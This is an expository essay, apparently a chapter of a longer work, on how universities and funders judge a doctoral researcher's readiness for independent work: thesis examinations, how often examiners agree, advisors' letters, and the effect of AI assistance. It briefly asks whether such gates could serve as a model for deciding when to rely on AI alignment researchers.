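# How academia judges readiness for independent research, and whether it is a model for relying on AI alignment researchers

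## What does it mean for a researcher to be ready to work unsupervised?

A doctoral student has an advisor who can approve or refuse the topic, the methods and the finished thesis. It usually takes some years beyond the doctorate to become independent, which means being free to choose and run one's own research without a supervisor's approval. Universities, employers and funders grant this standing in stages, through a series of gates where they decide whether to give a researcher more independence. For an academic scientist, the main gates are admission to a doctoral program, the qualifying examination, the thesis examination, a postdoctoral post and a first research grant.

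The people who decide at these gates are trying to estimate research judgment, which they cannot observe directly. Research judgment is the ability to choose a question worth asking, design a test of it, decide what the result shows, and know when to stop or seek help. A researcher's authority can be out of step with their judgment. A postdoctoral researcher with excellent judgment may have no say over what the laboratory works on, while a professor with a large grant may make poor decisions that nobody is in a position to overrule.

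### From admission to a first grant

The details vary by country and field. Suppose that a student, Ruth, applies to an American university for a doctorate in chemistry. The department's faculty decide whether to admit her based on her college grades, letters from her teachers and often her score on the GRE, a standardized admissions test. Lovitts (2008) reports in *The Transition to Independent Research* that science and engineering faculty say they admit only students with some research experience. Admission lets Ruth take courses and use a laboratory, but gives her very little freedom in research.

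She then needs an advisor. Gardner (2008), in *What's too much and what's too little?*, interviewed 40 doctoral students in chemistry and history at two American state universities. At one university, the history students chose an advisor when they applied, while the chemistry students chose later in the first year. For a chemist, the choice also determines her daily colleagues and, to a large degree, which problems she can work on.

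After a year or two of courses, Ruth takes the qualifying examination, in which a group of faculty members tests the breadth and depth of her knowledge and often her thesis plan. If she passes, she becomes a doctoral candidate. She has no more courses and may spend nearly all her time on her own project, as long as her advisor consents to its direction. British doctorates contain less coursework, and universities there tend to review progress instead. For example, the University of Hull's *Standards and Criteria for Research Degrees* requires every candidate to have a mid-year review and an annual progression meeting, at which staff assess whether the work is at the appropriate level.

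Some years later Ruth submits a thesis. Examiners read it and question her about it in an oral examination, called a viva or defense. Under the usual British terms, as set out by Oxford Brookes University, a candidate must do supervised research over an extended period, make an original contribution to a discipline or profession, and defend a thesis. Passing gives Ruth a title and makes her eligible for research posts, but it doesn't give her money, a laboratory or the right to set a research agenda.

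The next decision often belongs to a single professor, who reads Ruth's papers, asks her advisor for a letter and offers her a postdoctoral position, a temporary research job that the professor's grant typically pays for. Ruth may now design whole studies and guide younger students, within a program that somebody else has chosen. Postdocs do a great deal of the skilled work. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cite a 1999 study in which postdocs were first authors on 43 percent of research articles in the journal *Science*.

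Independence removes one check on a researcher, prior approval by a superior, and leaves the others in place. Ruth gains it with her first grant in her own name. A funding agency decides whether to award the grant, normally after established researchers have read her proposal and her record, and a university usually has to offer her a post and space too. She can then hire people, choose problems and change course without a supervisor's signature, but ethics committees, journal referees and the next grant panel can still stop her.

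### What the formal standards require

British universities define the doctorate by the descriptor in the Quality Assurance Agency's reference document, *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024). A candidate must have shown "the general ability to conceptualise, design and implement a project" that generates new knowledge, and to "adjust the project design in the light of unforeseen problems". The research must also be good enough to "merit publication".

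QAA separates the outcomes that universities must assess from the wider abilities that it expects a typical graduate to have developed. The assessed outcomes include designing a project and revising it when problems arise. The wider abilities include making informed judgments "often in the absence of complete data" and showing "largely autonomous initiative in complex and unpredictable situations", the closest QAA comes to describing independence. On a strict reading, then, examiners must satisfy themselves that Ruth can plan research and fix it when it goes wrong, but they may presume that she will do so unsupervised.

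The Council of the European Union's *A European framework to attract and retain research, innovation and entrepreneurial talents* (2023) gives EU governments a shared vocabulary for the whole research career. It sets out four researcher profiles, and the Council recommends that employers in every sector refer to them when advertising research jobs.

| Profile | The Council's wording | Where Ruth fits |
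|---|---|---|
| R1, First Stage Researcher | "doing research under supervision up to the point of a PhD" | Doctoral student |
| R2, Recognised Researcher | Has a PhD or its equivalent but has "not yet established a significant level of independence" | Postdoc |
| R3, Established Researcher | "able to independently develop their own research, attract funding, and lead a research group" | Grant holder with her own group |
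| R4, Leading Researcher | "recognised as leading their research field by their peers" | Perhaps later |

The Council of the European Union adds that the profiles are not necessarily stages on a progressive career path. Even so, the line between R2 and R3 shows that a doctorate leaves much about a researcher's independence undecided. Someone with a new doctorate can conceive and run a project by QAA's standard but may still lack significant independence by the Council's. Attracting funds and leading a group also depend on other people's decisions, so they are evidence of Ruth's judgment only to the extent that funders and hiring committees judge well.

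### Research judgment in a single project

Suppose Ruth's laboratory uses a catalyst made of fine platinum particles on a ceramic support. It loses most of its activity after about twenty runs, and her group then throws it away. Ruth thinks the loss is worth explaining because nobody has established its cause in this material, and a way to reverse it would make the catalyst much cheaper to use. She could instead have measured the decline more precisely than anyone before her, which would have been feasible but dull.

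She has two possible causes for the lost activity. The particles may have clumped together, leaving less surface for the reaction, or a carbon residue may have coated them. Gently heating them in air is a worthwhile test because it burns off carbon but does little to undo clumping. If heating restores the activity, the cause was probably residue, and if the activity stays low, it was probably clumping.

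About half of the activity comes back, but residue may have caused more than half of the damage. The heating may have burned off only part of the carbon, or it may have clumped some particles itself. So Ruth heats a fresh sample in the same way. If that sample loses activity too, the treatment does harm of its own, and residue caused more than half of the damage. Nobody told her to run this control, and she could have written up the project without it.

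Ruth also needs to see the particles, which takes an electron microscope and someone experienced in reading its images. She could spend six weeks teaching herself, but an afternoon with a microscopist might end the project or change its direction, so she shows judgment if she asks for help early.

### Why good grades do not establish it

Almost nothing in that project resembles a course assignment. An engineering professor in Lovitts's study pointed out that students know an assigned problem has an answer that won't take too long to find, because otherwise nobody would have assigned it. In research, he said, most attempts fail, and the researcher has to work out what else to try. A physicist in the same study thought fruitless activity could easily take up 95 percent of the time on some projects.

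Lovitts described the problem in an earlier article, *Being a good course‐taker is not enough* (2005). Doctoral programs typically admit students because they did well in courses, but universities award the PhD for independent research. Faculty acknowledge that they cannot predict who will make the transition from undergraduate records, or even from the first year of graduate school. For the 2008 study, she held 14 focus groups with 55 professors from seven departments at each of two research universities. On average, they had been professors for 25 years and had advised 15 dissertations. She asked them to describe students who had become independent researchers easily and students who had struggled or never managed it.

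The students who struggled often had excellent records. One psychology student had outstanding grades and a national fellowship but could not solve practical problems in the laboratory, and she finished only because other people solved them for her. Another was clever and skilled at lab work but could not design the perfect experiment, would not run an imperfect one, and left. Economists at both universities described students with top marks who could not find an idea for a dissertation. One also remembered a student with unremarkable grades who proposed using a concept from class to solve a puzzle in international economics that the professor had not known existed. The faculty called the ability to find ideas unaided a "very powerful predictor" of later research.

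The professors told these stories from memory, already knowing how each had ended. After the first three focus groups, Lovitts adopted theories of creativity as her framework and took her categories from them, so the stories' close fit with those theories is weaker confirmation than it looks. She also chose professors who had advised many students, and she warns that their views may not be typical.

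Some harder evidence points the same way. One economics department studied what predicted the quality of its dissertations and found that the largest factor, the quantitative GRE score, explained very little of the variation. Several studies that Lovitts cites found no difference in grades between students who completed the doctorate and students who did not, but none of them separated people who left during coursework from people who left during research. The departments had also turned away most applicants with poor records before the comparison began, so nearly all the students had good grades and there was little difference to measure. Weak coursework still matters, since the professors described some students who failed courses or the qualifying examination and never reached the research stage. A good record may well be close to necessary, but it doesn't show whether Ruth would have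 thought of heating the fresh sample.

Gardner interviewed doctoral students and had not planned to ask about independence, but it came up in every interview. She divides the doctorate into three phases: admission and the first months, coursework up to the examinations, and candidacy, when students lose the structure they have relied on since school. A chemistry student in candidacy said that she did badly without defined goals and had realized that her laboratory would not give her any, and another student said that research comes with "no solution manual".

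The students called the difficulty "hand-holding". Brenda, a historian (all the names are pseudonyms), said that too much of it keeps a student from ever learning to think alone, but that a student who gets too little will fail. Karen, a chemist, had an advisor who told her to become more independent and then ignored her for months when she proposed a different way of doing something. Lynn's advisor left her alone so much that she wished he would sometimes tell her what he wanted and by when. Gardner's phases are a composite, because she spoke to students at different points in their degrees rather than following the same people throughout. All 40 studied in a single American state.

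The dilemma matters to anyone who has to judge these students later. If Karen publishes a good paper, an outsider cannot easily tell whether she made the choices in it, and if Lynn's project fails, it may be because nobody taught her. A psychologist told Lovitts that some students finish "without really ever passing the independent criteria", because an advisor has helped them so much that he feels the dissertation is partly his own. Since supervised work is joint work, examiners have to guess how much of it the student did.

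### How to tell whether a gate works

To tell whether an assessment of readiness works, one has to know whether the judges agree with each other and whether their verdicts predict how researchers later perform. Stories about brilliant students who failed and ordinary ones who flourished cannot show this.

Reliability is the extent to which different judges of the same person or work reach the same verdict. Some agreement happens by chance. If two examiners each passed 90 of the same 100 theses at random, they would agree on about 82, so examiners with that pass rate who agree on 85 are doing only slightly better than chance. Judges who agree can also all be wrong, for instance if they all mistake fluent writing for sound reasoning.

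Predictive validity is how well a verdict forecasts later performance. Suppose a committee rates 50 students as strong and 50 as weak. If 30 of the strong group and 15 of the weak group have done good independent research ten years later, the ratings helped predict who would do it. If the numbers were 23 and 22, the ratings were hardly better than chance.

Figures for both groups are rarely available because usually only those who passed a gate get the chance to perform afterwards (the selection problem). Suppose a funder supports 20 of 100 applicants, and 15 of the 20 do excellent work. If 60 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done equally well with the money, the funder chose no better than a lottery would have, even though its results look like a success. Evidence is also missing for many of those who pass. According to *About Postgraduate Research*, a guide from the UK Council for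 Graduate Education (UKCGE), only a small proportion of people with doctorates now enter academia, so most successful candidates never have the career of independent academic research that would show whether their examiners were right.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and developers plan to give AI systems a growing share of it. As long as people can check each result, those systems are somewhat like supervised students. Deferring to an AI system goes further, because it means acting on the system's work or decisions without being able to check them fully, much as a funder relies on Ruth without repeating her experiments. When a reporter for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* asked alignment researchers which tests they used to decide whether a system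 was ready to take on alignment research, they knew of no public benchmark and no consensus on what would be good enough. Universities and funders have long decided whether people are ready to do research unsupervised. Medicine makes such decisions differently, releasing trainees from supervision one clinical activity at a time.

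## What does a thesis examination test, and how consistent are its verdicts?

Ruth's thesis on the catalyst is the first large piece of her research that people other than her advisor will formally judge as a whole. Where she studies partly determines what they can learn from it, because countries differ in who examines a thesis, whether the examiners meet the candidate and whether the advisor votes.

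### Four ways to examine a thesis

The table gives the usual arrangements, though individual universities depart from them in many details.

| Form | Who chooses the examiners | Does the supervisor vote? | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American committee defense | Student and advisor, with the university's approval | Yes | Pass, pass with revisions, second attempt, fail |
| British closed viva | University, usually on the supervisor's suggestion | No | Pass, corrections, resubmission, lower degree, fail |
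| Australian written reports | University, usually on the supervisor's suggestion | No | Accept, minor or substantial corrections, resubmission, fail |
| Dutch or Nordic public defense | University, usually on the supervisor's or department's proposal | Normally no | Permission to defend or not, then pass or fail |

At Ruth's American university, she and her advisor assemble a committee of perhaps four or five professors, often with one from another department. The committee usually approves her thesis plan, may comment on her drafts, and schedules the defense once her advisor considers the thesis ready. Ruth gives a talk, often open to the public, and answers questions. The committee then votes in private. Her advisor has a stake in the result, but also knows better than anyone else in the room which parts of the work Ruth did alone.

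A British university normally appoints two examiners, one from its own staff and one from outside, neither of whom supervised the candidate. They read the thesis separately, question the candidate together in a private oral examination (the viva) and agree on a recommendation. The University of Sheffield's *Examination outcomes and reports* allows them to recommend the doctorate after major corrections, ask for a revised thesis with or without another viva, offer a Master of Philosophy instead, or refuse the degree. Corrections are normal, and Ulster University's *Recommendations of the Board of Examiners* gives candidates three or six months to finish them.

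An Australian candidate may never meet her examiners. Each examiner independently sends a detailed written report to a university committee, which considers all the reports and makes the final decision (Lawson, Marsh and Tansley, *Examining the Examiners*, 2003). Holbrook, Bourke and colleagues (2008) found in *Consistency and inconsistency in PhD thesis examination* that 58 percent of Australian universities used three external examiners and the rest used two. Almost half of the examiners worked abroad. Each examiner recommends that the university accept the thesis as it stands, ask for minor corrections, ask for more substantial corrections, have the candidate revise and resubmit it for re-examination, or fail it.

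In the Netherlands and much of the Nordic region, most of the judging happens before the public defense. A Dutch supervisor first approves the manuscript, and a committee on which the supervisor has no vote then decides whether the candidate may defend it. The Dutch defense is a ceremony of about an hour, and candidates almost never fail at that stage. Norwegian and Finnish universities also have outside experts read the thesis before they allow a defense. In Sweden the formal decision comes after the defense. A visiting opponent discusses the thesis with the candidate in public, and a committee of three or five then meets in private and passes or fails it. The thesis is normally in print by then, so the committee doesn't send it back for corrections as British examiners would.

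### What examiners look for

Mullins and Kiley (2002), in *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*, interviewed 30 experienced examiners at five Australian universities. The examiners wanted a sensible question, a coherent argument, some originality and signs that the student could criticize her own work. They also wanted enough research, which the scientists often put at two to four good journal articles. Only a third of the examiners considered the university's own criteria when judging a thesis. The others were confident they knew the standard in their field.

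*A study of the PhD examination* (Houston, 2018) observed ten vivas at six British institutions and interviewed 43 people who had taken part in examinations as candidates, examiners, supervisors or chairs. Houston groups what examiners looked for under originality, publishability, research competence and intellectual rigor. Examiners also cared about personal qualities such as integrity and leadership, which the formal outcome does not record.

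Examiners agree less about whether they are judging a document or a person. When Mullins and Kiley asked whether an oral examination would be useful, all four humanities examiners said they were examining the text, not what the student could add in conversation. The mathematicians and engineers, and most of the other scientists and social scientists, wanted to question the student about anything unclear, because they saw her as a potential researcher and the thesis as a sample of what she could do. But they looked for the potential to work independently and did not require her to be independent already.

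The examiners in Mullins and Kiley's study typically spent the equivalent of three or four full days on a thesis, but most had formed an impression of its quality by the end of the second or third chapter, often from the literature review. If the review was poor, they read the rest more critically. Typing errors and faulty references made them suspect that the experiments were careless too. Half of them admitted that published papers improved their opinion of a thesis, and one felt that after two or three good publications you could "put your feet up". Several expected good work from a good department and judged a disappointing thesis more harshly if it came from one.

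These cues save time and may well be informative, but they don't show the student's judgment directly. Some examiners pointed out that a strong publication record or a famous laboratory may owe more to the supervisor than to the student. Mullins and Kiley also relied on the examiners' own accounts. Several interviewees said they probably had biases they were unaware of, and the researchers suspected that some had not been completely frank about the influence of a supervisor's reputation.

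Examiners' written reports are a partial check on what they say in interviews. *Qualities and Characteristics in the Written Reports of Doctoral Thesis Examiners* (Holbrook, Bourke and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 303 reports on 101 theses at one Australian university and measured how much text examiners gave to each topic. Comments on the analysis and reporting of results took up 43 percent of the text. The significance of the work and its contribution took up 9 percent, the choice of method 7 percent, and the scope of the study, including its research questions, 3 percent. Comments on scope often just restated what the thesis was about. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that examiners join the process after the proposal stage and comment mainly on what they feel they can still influence.

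If that is right, examiners focus mostly on one component of research judgment, deciding what a result shows. They write far less about whether the question was worth asking, which the advisor or a committee may have settled years before. They can also seldom tell from a finished thesis whether the student knew when to stop or ask for help, since she has no reason to describe the six weeks she nearly wasted on the microscope. Word counts are only a rough guide to importance, however, because an examiner can dismiss a worthless question in a sentence but may need three pages to list faults in the statistics.

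### How often examiners disagree

When two examiners announce a joint verdict, outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed at first. British universities have procedures for examiners who cannot agree. Under De Montfort University's *Examination outcomes* (2013), the university may accept a majority recommendation that an external examiner supports, follow the external examiners, or appoint another external examiner, who does not learn what the others recommended. But these procedures cover only the disagreements that examiners could not settle through discussion.

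Australian reports are much better evidence of reliability, because the examiners write them separately. The 2008 study by Holbrook and colleagues covered 2,121 reports on 804 theses, about 100 recent doctorates from each of eight universities. They counted a report as discrepant if the examiner would have accepted the thesis with at most minor changes but the committee required resubmission, or if the examiner recommended resubmission or failure but the committee accepted the thesis with at most minor changes.

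By this measure, 37 of the 2,121 reports were discrepant, or less than 2 percent. They affected 33 of the 804 theses, or 4 percent. The share of theses affected was 9 percent in engineering, 7 percent in the arts, humanities and social sciences, 6 percent in education, 3 percent in health and zero in science. Holbrook and colleagues called the consistency between examiners remarkable and concluded that universities did not need to impose written standards from outside.

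The figure compares each examiner with the committee, not with the other examiners, so it can miss large disagreements between examiners. Suppose one examiner accepts Ruth's thesis as it stands, another wants it resubmitted, and the committee settles on substantial corrections. The two examiners are three categories apart on a five-category scale, but neither report counts as discrepant.

The 4 percent is also a share of all theses, including the many that were never in doubt. Examiners who pass nearly every thesis will nearly always agree, like the two who passed 90 in 100 at random. The rate of disagreement among doubtful theses would be more informative. If at least one examiner had wanted resubmission or failure for 80 of the 804 theses, and those 80 included all 33 disputed cases, the rate would be 41 percent, but the 80 is invented and the rate depends heavily on it. The sample also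 probably leaves out candidates who failed, or who gave up when the examiners sent the thesis back, because the universities supplied their most recent completed doctorates. Examiners may have disagreed about those candidates more than about most.

Other researchers have found more disagreement. Golding, Sharmini and Lazarovitch (2014) reviewed 30 articles on thesis examination in *What examiners do*. They cite three in which examiners' recommendations varied more, although those three counted any difference, even one between minor and slightly larger corrections. They conclude that examiners generally agree on whether a thesis should pass and disagree more often about how much further work it needs. This seems a fair reading, but it does not independently confirm the 804-thesis study, because members of Holbrook's group wrote or co-wrote about half of the articles reviewed.

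An examiner's verdict may also depend on things other than the thesis. Bourke, Hattie and Anderson (2004), in *Predicting examiner recommendations on Ph.D. theses*, studied 804 reports on 301 theses at three Australian universities and found that the examiner's location was among the factors related to the recommendation. Examiners in different places may apply different standards, or universities may send different kinds of thesis abroad.

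### How committees settle a disagreement

When examiners' reports conflicted, Australian committees mostly weighed the arguments instead of counting the recommendations. Holbrook and colleagues examined four cases in which the committee overruled most or all of the examiners. In one, two examiners recommended acceptance and a third wanted resubmission. But one of the two favorable examiners had complained, like the third, that the thesis lacked depth and analytical strength, and the other had noted some incoherence and misunderstanding. The committee followed the third examiner, which was a reasonable reading of the reports.

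Another decision is harder to defend. Two examiners praised the thesis for its originality, methods and use of the literature, but the committee sent it back after a third attacked every aspect of it and complained, among other things, that the candidate had misread the examiner's own work. The third report was long, aggressive and full of authoritative detail, while the favorable ones gave fewer specifics and little evidence of their writers' expertise. Holbrook and colleagues describe three of the four decisions as explicable because at least two examiners had written similar comments, but in this case the committee went against the two who agreed. A committee without specialists in the field can easily mistake a detailed, confident report for a correct one.

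In the third case, the committee accepted an unconventional thesis with minor corrections, although two examiners wanted it resubmitted. In the fourth, two examiners wanted resubmission and the other wanted major corrections. All three were scathing about the writing, and two criticized the experimental method. The committee only invited the candidate to make corrections, a decision Holbrook and colleagues call inexplicable.

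Holbrook and colleagues find the 33 disputed theses reassuring as a group, because satisfied and dissatisfied examiners gave similar shares of their reports to most topics. The two sides differed on 8 of 29 types of comment where the committee had required resubmission, and on only 3 where it had accepted the thesis. The researchers infer that the examiners had noticed much the same things but made different recommendations. This is weak evidence of agreement, because with 22 theses in one group and 11 in the other, the comparisons could easily miss real differences, and two examiners can give equal space to an experiment and draw opposite conclusions about it.

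### Why so few candidates fail

Outright failure is rare. Golding and colleagues put the share of examiners who recommend it below 1 percent. Examiners recommended failure in two of the 303 reports from one Australian university. The 30 examiners Mullins and Kiley interviewed had examined more than 300 theses between them and recalled ten failures, or about 3 percent.

The rules partly explain this. De Montfort University's *The examiners recommendation* (2013) says that examiners should not normally fail a thesis the first time they see it unless they think the candidate could not revise it to an acceptable standard. Otherwise, they should ask for a revised version. Under a rule like this, a seriously deficient thesis can avoid being failed, but the examiners may still have enforced a demanding standard by requiring another year's work.

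Many weak candidates also never reach an examiner. Houston cites 2005 estimates from the body that then funded English universities, which expected 71 to 82 percent of full-time research students and 34 to 62 percent of part-time students to finish eventually. On those figures, at least 18 percent of full-time students do not finish, many times the share whom examiners fail. But students also leave because of money, illness or a better job, so not every departure reflects poor research.

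Supervisors screen out some weak theses before examination. Examiners told Mullins and Kiley that a competent supervisor should not let a student submit a thesis that might fail, and one said that second-rate theses would not come out of a particular well-known laboratory. But supervisors can misjudge whether a thesis is good enough. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Case Summaries* (2024) describe a British candidate whose supervisors had given consistently positive feedback. The examiners refused the doctorate and offered only a chance to resubmit for a master's degree. The adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints against universities, rejected the candidate's complaint.

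There are signs of leniency too. The examiners in Mullins and Kiley's study were reluctant to fail a thesis that had taken a talented student three or four years, and some also mentioned the extra work a major rewrite would create for everyone. One humanities examiner said of theses that apply standard theories in a pedestrian way, "It's not wrong, and you can't fail it." Almost all the examiners agreed that supervisors should not send a doubtful thesis to inexperienced examiners, whom they considered too harsh. If supervisors follow that advice, the weakest theses go to the more lenient examiners.

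A university could separate the two explanations by mixing some theses that supervisors had advised students not to submit in with the ordinary ones examiners read. If examiners failed most of the theses supervisors had advised against, the filter would explain the low failure rate. If they passed most of those theses, the standard would be lax. None of the studies above did this. On present evidence, filtering and the chance to resubmit probably explain much of why few theses fail, but a low failure rate is not evidence that the standard is high.

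It also limits what a pass can predict. If 99 of 100 examined candidates eventually get the degree, the verdict cannot separate future leaders from people who will never have another research idea. Houston's interviewees acknowledged that successful candidates vary widely in achievement. Many still preferred a simple pass or fail, because they doubted that universities could agree on grading criteria and expected grades to bring more subjectivity and inflation. An employer would therefore need other evidence to judge how good Ruth is.

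### What a viva adds to the text

Suppose Ruth's examiners have read her chapter on the catalyst and think it is sound. Heating a fresh sample as a control may not have been her idea, and they want to know whether she understands why it mattered. So they ask what she would have concluded if the fresh sample had kept all its activity. A good answer is that heating probably does no harm by itself, which leaves unburned carbon or earlier clumping to explain the activity that did not return. She has to work this out on the spot, because the thesis reports only what happened.

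An examiner might then object that the fresh sample was a poor comparison. It had no carbon on it, and burning carbon gives off heat, so the used particles may have become hotter than the fresh ones and clumped more. If Ruth has thought about this, she can say what she did to limit the extra heating. If she hasn't, conceding the point and suggesting a slower burn with less oxygen would be a good sign, while insisting that the control settled everything would be a bad one. Her answers also help show that she wrote the chapter and made the choices in it, although a student can learn to explain her advisor's decision.

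This is close to the formal criteria. The University of Sheffield expects candidates to show, through the thesis and the oral examination together, that they can formulate appropriate questions, choose techniques to answer them, explain to others why the questions are worth asking, and accept critical analysis of their work. A thesis alone can show some of this, but not how the candidate responds to an objection they did not foresee.

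Golding and colleagues conclude from several studies that most examiners have made up their minds before the viva and use it to confirm their assessment. Houston found that the thesis was central, and that the viva carried more weight when the thesis was borderline. Her ten cases could not show much about borderline candidates, since she writes in her acknowledgments that all of the people she observed "so obviously deserved their PhDs". Few studies observe vivas directly. Morley, Leonard and David (2013), in *British PhD assessment*, point out that a well-known earlier study of doctoral students had to rely on supervisors' and students' recollections of vivas.

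The rules do allow the viva to affect the verdict. Sheffield's examiners can withhold the degree and order another oral examination without requiring any change to the thesis, which would make little sense if the viva were a formality. To find out how much it matters, a university could have each examiner record a recommendation before the viva and compare it with the final one. It would also need to separate the effect of the candidate's answers from the effect of discussion between the examiners, since Golding and colleagues report that examiners who disagree tend to converge once they can negotiate. Even if only one verdict in 20 changed, the viva could be worth holding, provided that the changes were in doubtful cases and were usually right.

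New Zealand's universities combine written reports with an oral exam and use the reports to decide whether the oral should go ahead. Under the University of Canterbury's *PhD Examiner Guidelines*, if the two examiners disagree about whether the candidate is ready, the chair of the oral tries to get them to agree, and a dean decides the more serious cases. The University of Auckland's *Doctoral Examination Procedures* require the university to invite at least one supervisor to comment when an examiner recommends against an oral. The supervisor can therefore comment when an outside reader is most likely to have misunderstood the work, or when the supervisor most wants to rescue it.

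### When AI may have helped with the thesis

Generative AI makes the quality of a thesis weaker evidence of its author's ability. Two decades before ChatGPT, the examiners Mullins and Kiley interviewed treated a fluent literature review and accurate references as signs of a careful researcher. Those signs were useful only because careless researchers had trouble producing them.

Suppose 50 of 100 theses report careful research and the other 50 careless research. Before AI tools, 45 of the careful theses and 15 of the careless ones have clean prose and correct references, so a clean thesis has a 75 percent chance (45 out of 60) of being careful. If the tools raise the number of clean theses to 48 in each group, the chance falls to 50 percent, and the examiner learns nothing from the presentation. These figures are made up, but presentation becomes less informative whenever a tool helps the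 weaker group more.

AI systems can improve a thesis's presentation, but the bigger problem is that they can also propose the research question, write the analysis code or suggest a control. An examiner may then correctly judge the reasoning to be good but wrongly credit it to the student. Thesis examinations have always had this difficulty with help from supervisors, as with any joint work, but an advisor can at least tell the committee how much help a student needed. A chatbot's contribution may leave a fuller record, since the student could keep every exchange, but she may be the only person who knows the record exists.

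Many universities ask candidates to disclose their use of AI and hold them responsible for everything they submit. These rules are easy to adopt and help honest students know what is acceptable, but they do little about students who conceal their use. An examiner also can't determine from a truthful declaration whether Ruth could have thought of the control herself. Software that tries to detect machine-written prose doesn't help with this either, because a student can put a borrowed idea into her own words.

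The Australian form is the most exposed, because examiners there normally see only the text. *Enhancing Institutional Support to Ensure Timely PhD Completions in Law* (Lindley, Skead and Montalto, 2020) reported that oral examinations were becoming more common in Australia. This change began before ChatGPT was released, so it had other causes, but the case for it is now stronger.

An oral examination is only a partial remedy, because a candidate can rehearse with a chatbot until she can explain every page. Examiners would learn more if they gave her an unfamiliar result and had her say, without using AI, what she would do next. They could also ask for her dated laboratory notes and the records of her yearly progress reviews, which would show how the project changed and when. An outside examiner who has three or four days will not read much of this material, but her advisor saw most of the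 work as it happened.

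## How well can advisors judge the researchers they train?

Ruth's advisor has watched her work for about five years. He remembers the failed experiments that aren't in her thesis, and he knows whether she asked the microscopist for help after an afternoon or after six weeks. A professor considering her for a postdoctoral position will therefore want a letter from him.

The letter is useful only if the advisor has judged Ruth accurately and is willing to write down what he thinks. There is reason to doubt both, although letters predict some later outcomes.

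### What an advisor sees, and what he has reason to say

A viva can show whether Ruth concedes a good objection, but her advisor sees whether she redesigns the experiment the following week, comes back with a better argument, or agrees but changes nothing. He also sees her choose a next step when nobody knows what will work, and he can compare her with the other students he has trained.

However, the advisor has never seen his student work without a supervisor. If he points out a flaw in her design at their Monday meeting, neither of them learns whether she would have found it herself by Friday. He therefore learns less about how she would manage alone when he supervises her more carefully.

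He may not see much of the daily work either. Feldon, Litson and colleagues note in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* that as scientific teams have grown, lab heads often have less direct contact with students. Someone who runs a group of fifteen may know Ruth mainly from the slides she presents at group meetings, and a postdoc may have helped her prepare them.

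Advisors also have reasons not to be candid. A student who gets a good post reflects well on the laboratory, and after five years her advisor probably likes her and feels he owes her something. Some advisors have the opposite motive, since a productive student takes her skills with her when she leaves. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that people rarely ask someone who dislikes them for a letter, that many referees decline if they could only write a weak one, and that the referee's personality may affect the content more than the candidate's ability does.

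Inflated praise can then lead other advisors to inflate theirs. Once most advisors call their students outstanding, an advisor who calls Ruth "very good" harms her, even if he means it as high praise. He can protect her only by exaggerating as much as they do.

### Do mentors know what their students can do?

Even a candid advisor can be wrong. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compares three assessments of the same science and engineering students' research skills: the students' own, their faculty mentors', and independent raters' scores of research proposals the students had written.

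Mentors and students usually named different strengths and weaknesses. When they named the same skill, they disagreed about whether it was a strength or a weakness in 44 percent of cases in the autumn and 75 percent in the spring. If each had tossed a coin, they would have disagreed about half the time. For most skills, neither the mentors' nor the students' opinions matched the proposal scores more often than chance.

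These percentages are less precise than they look. The abstract doesn't give the number of pairs, but a related analysis by the same research group had full data on 95 students, so the number is probably in the dozens. The 44 and 75 percent also cover only the skills that both people mentioned, and these may have differed between autumn and spring. With so few cases, mentors who judged somewhat better than chance could easily appear no better than chance.

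Whether the mentors were wrong also depends on how well the proposals measure research skill. In *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues (2013) paid 100 students to write such a proposal in the autumn, on a topic of their choice, and revise it in the spring. The students had the scoring criteria in advance. At least two raters, who did not know who the students were, scored each proposal from 0 (absent) to 3 (proficient) on ten skills, including framing a hypothesis, designing the experiment and considering alternative explanations. When the raters differed, they discussed the proposal until they agreed.

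This is a fairer test than asking people for their impressions, and because each student had to write the proposal alone, it reflects an advisor's contribution less than a published paper would. But a proposal doesn't show whether Ruth can get an unreliable reactor to work, persist through a bad winter or notice an odd reading when it appears. Some students also described results they expected but did not yet have. A mentor who disagreed with the score may have misjudged the student, or may have seen something in the laboratory that the proposal didn't show.

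The mentors' poor performance is still worrying because the proposals covered things an advisor ought to know, such as whether a student can design a sound experiment. eCampus News' *New study reveals STEM mentors are not always as effective* reports that the researchers attributed this performance to demands on faculty time. That explanation is plausible, but comparing ratings with proposals doesn't test it.

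### Which skills come early and which come late

An advisor can go wrong by generalizing from the skills that students acquire first. Timmerman and colleagues split their 100 students at the median into 51 with at most two semesters of research experience and 49 with more. In the autumn the experienced students were better at placing their work in context, using the research literature, framing testable hypotheses and presenting data. By spring the novices had improved on the first three. The experienced students had not improved on those, but they had become better at analyzing data and drawing conclusions from it.

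Neither group improved significantly at considering alternative explanations and the limits of their own study. Even the experienced students averaged at the intermediate level on only two skills at the start of the year, context and use of the literature.

Timmerman and colleagues infer that students learn to position a question within a field before they learn to interpret what they find. Since they studied mostly first- and second-year students for one academic year, the later part of this sequence is partly a guess, but it fits Ruth's case. In her second year she could probably have explained why a dying catalyst matters and cited the right papers. Realizing that the heat treatment itself might have damaged the particles requires considering alternative explanations, a skill in which neither group improved much. An advisor impressed by her command of the literature would have had little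 basis for predicting that she would think of it.

There is some evidence that advisors respond to real differences between students, whatever they say when asked to rate them. *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2016) found that students with strong first proposals improved more over the year than students with weak ones. In interviews, the stronger students were also more likely to say that their advisors demanded independence. Perhaps the advisors had noticed who was ready for it. But if having to work independently also helps students improve, an advisor's early opinion partly causes the improvement that later seems to confirm it.

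### The people who see the daily work

Postdocs and senior students often work a few feet from the student the advisor has to judge. Feldon, Litson and colleagues recruited 336 doctoral students who had started in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014, and analyzed data on 297 of them. Each year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing they had produced alone, and two raters scored it on twelve skills. About 35 percent of the students improved steadily, while roughly half stayed level or declined slightly.

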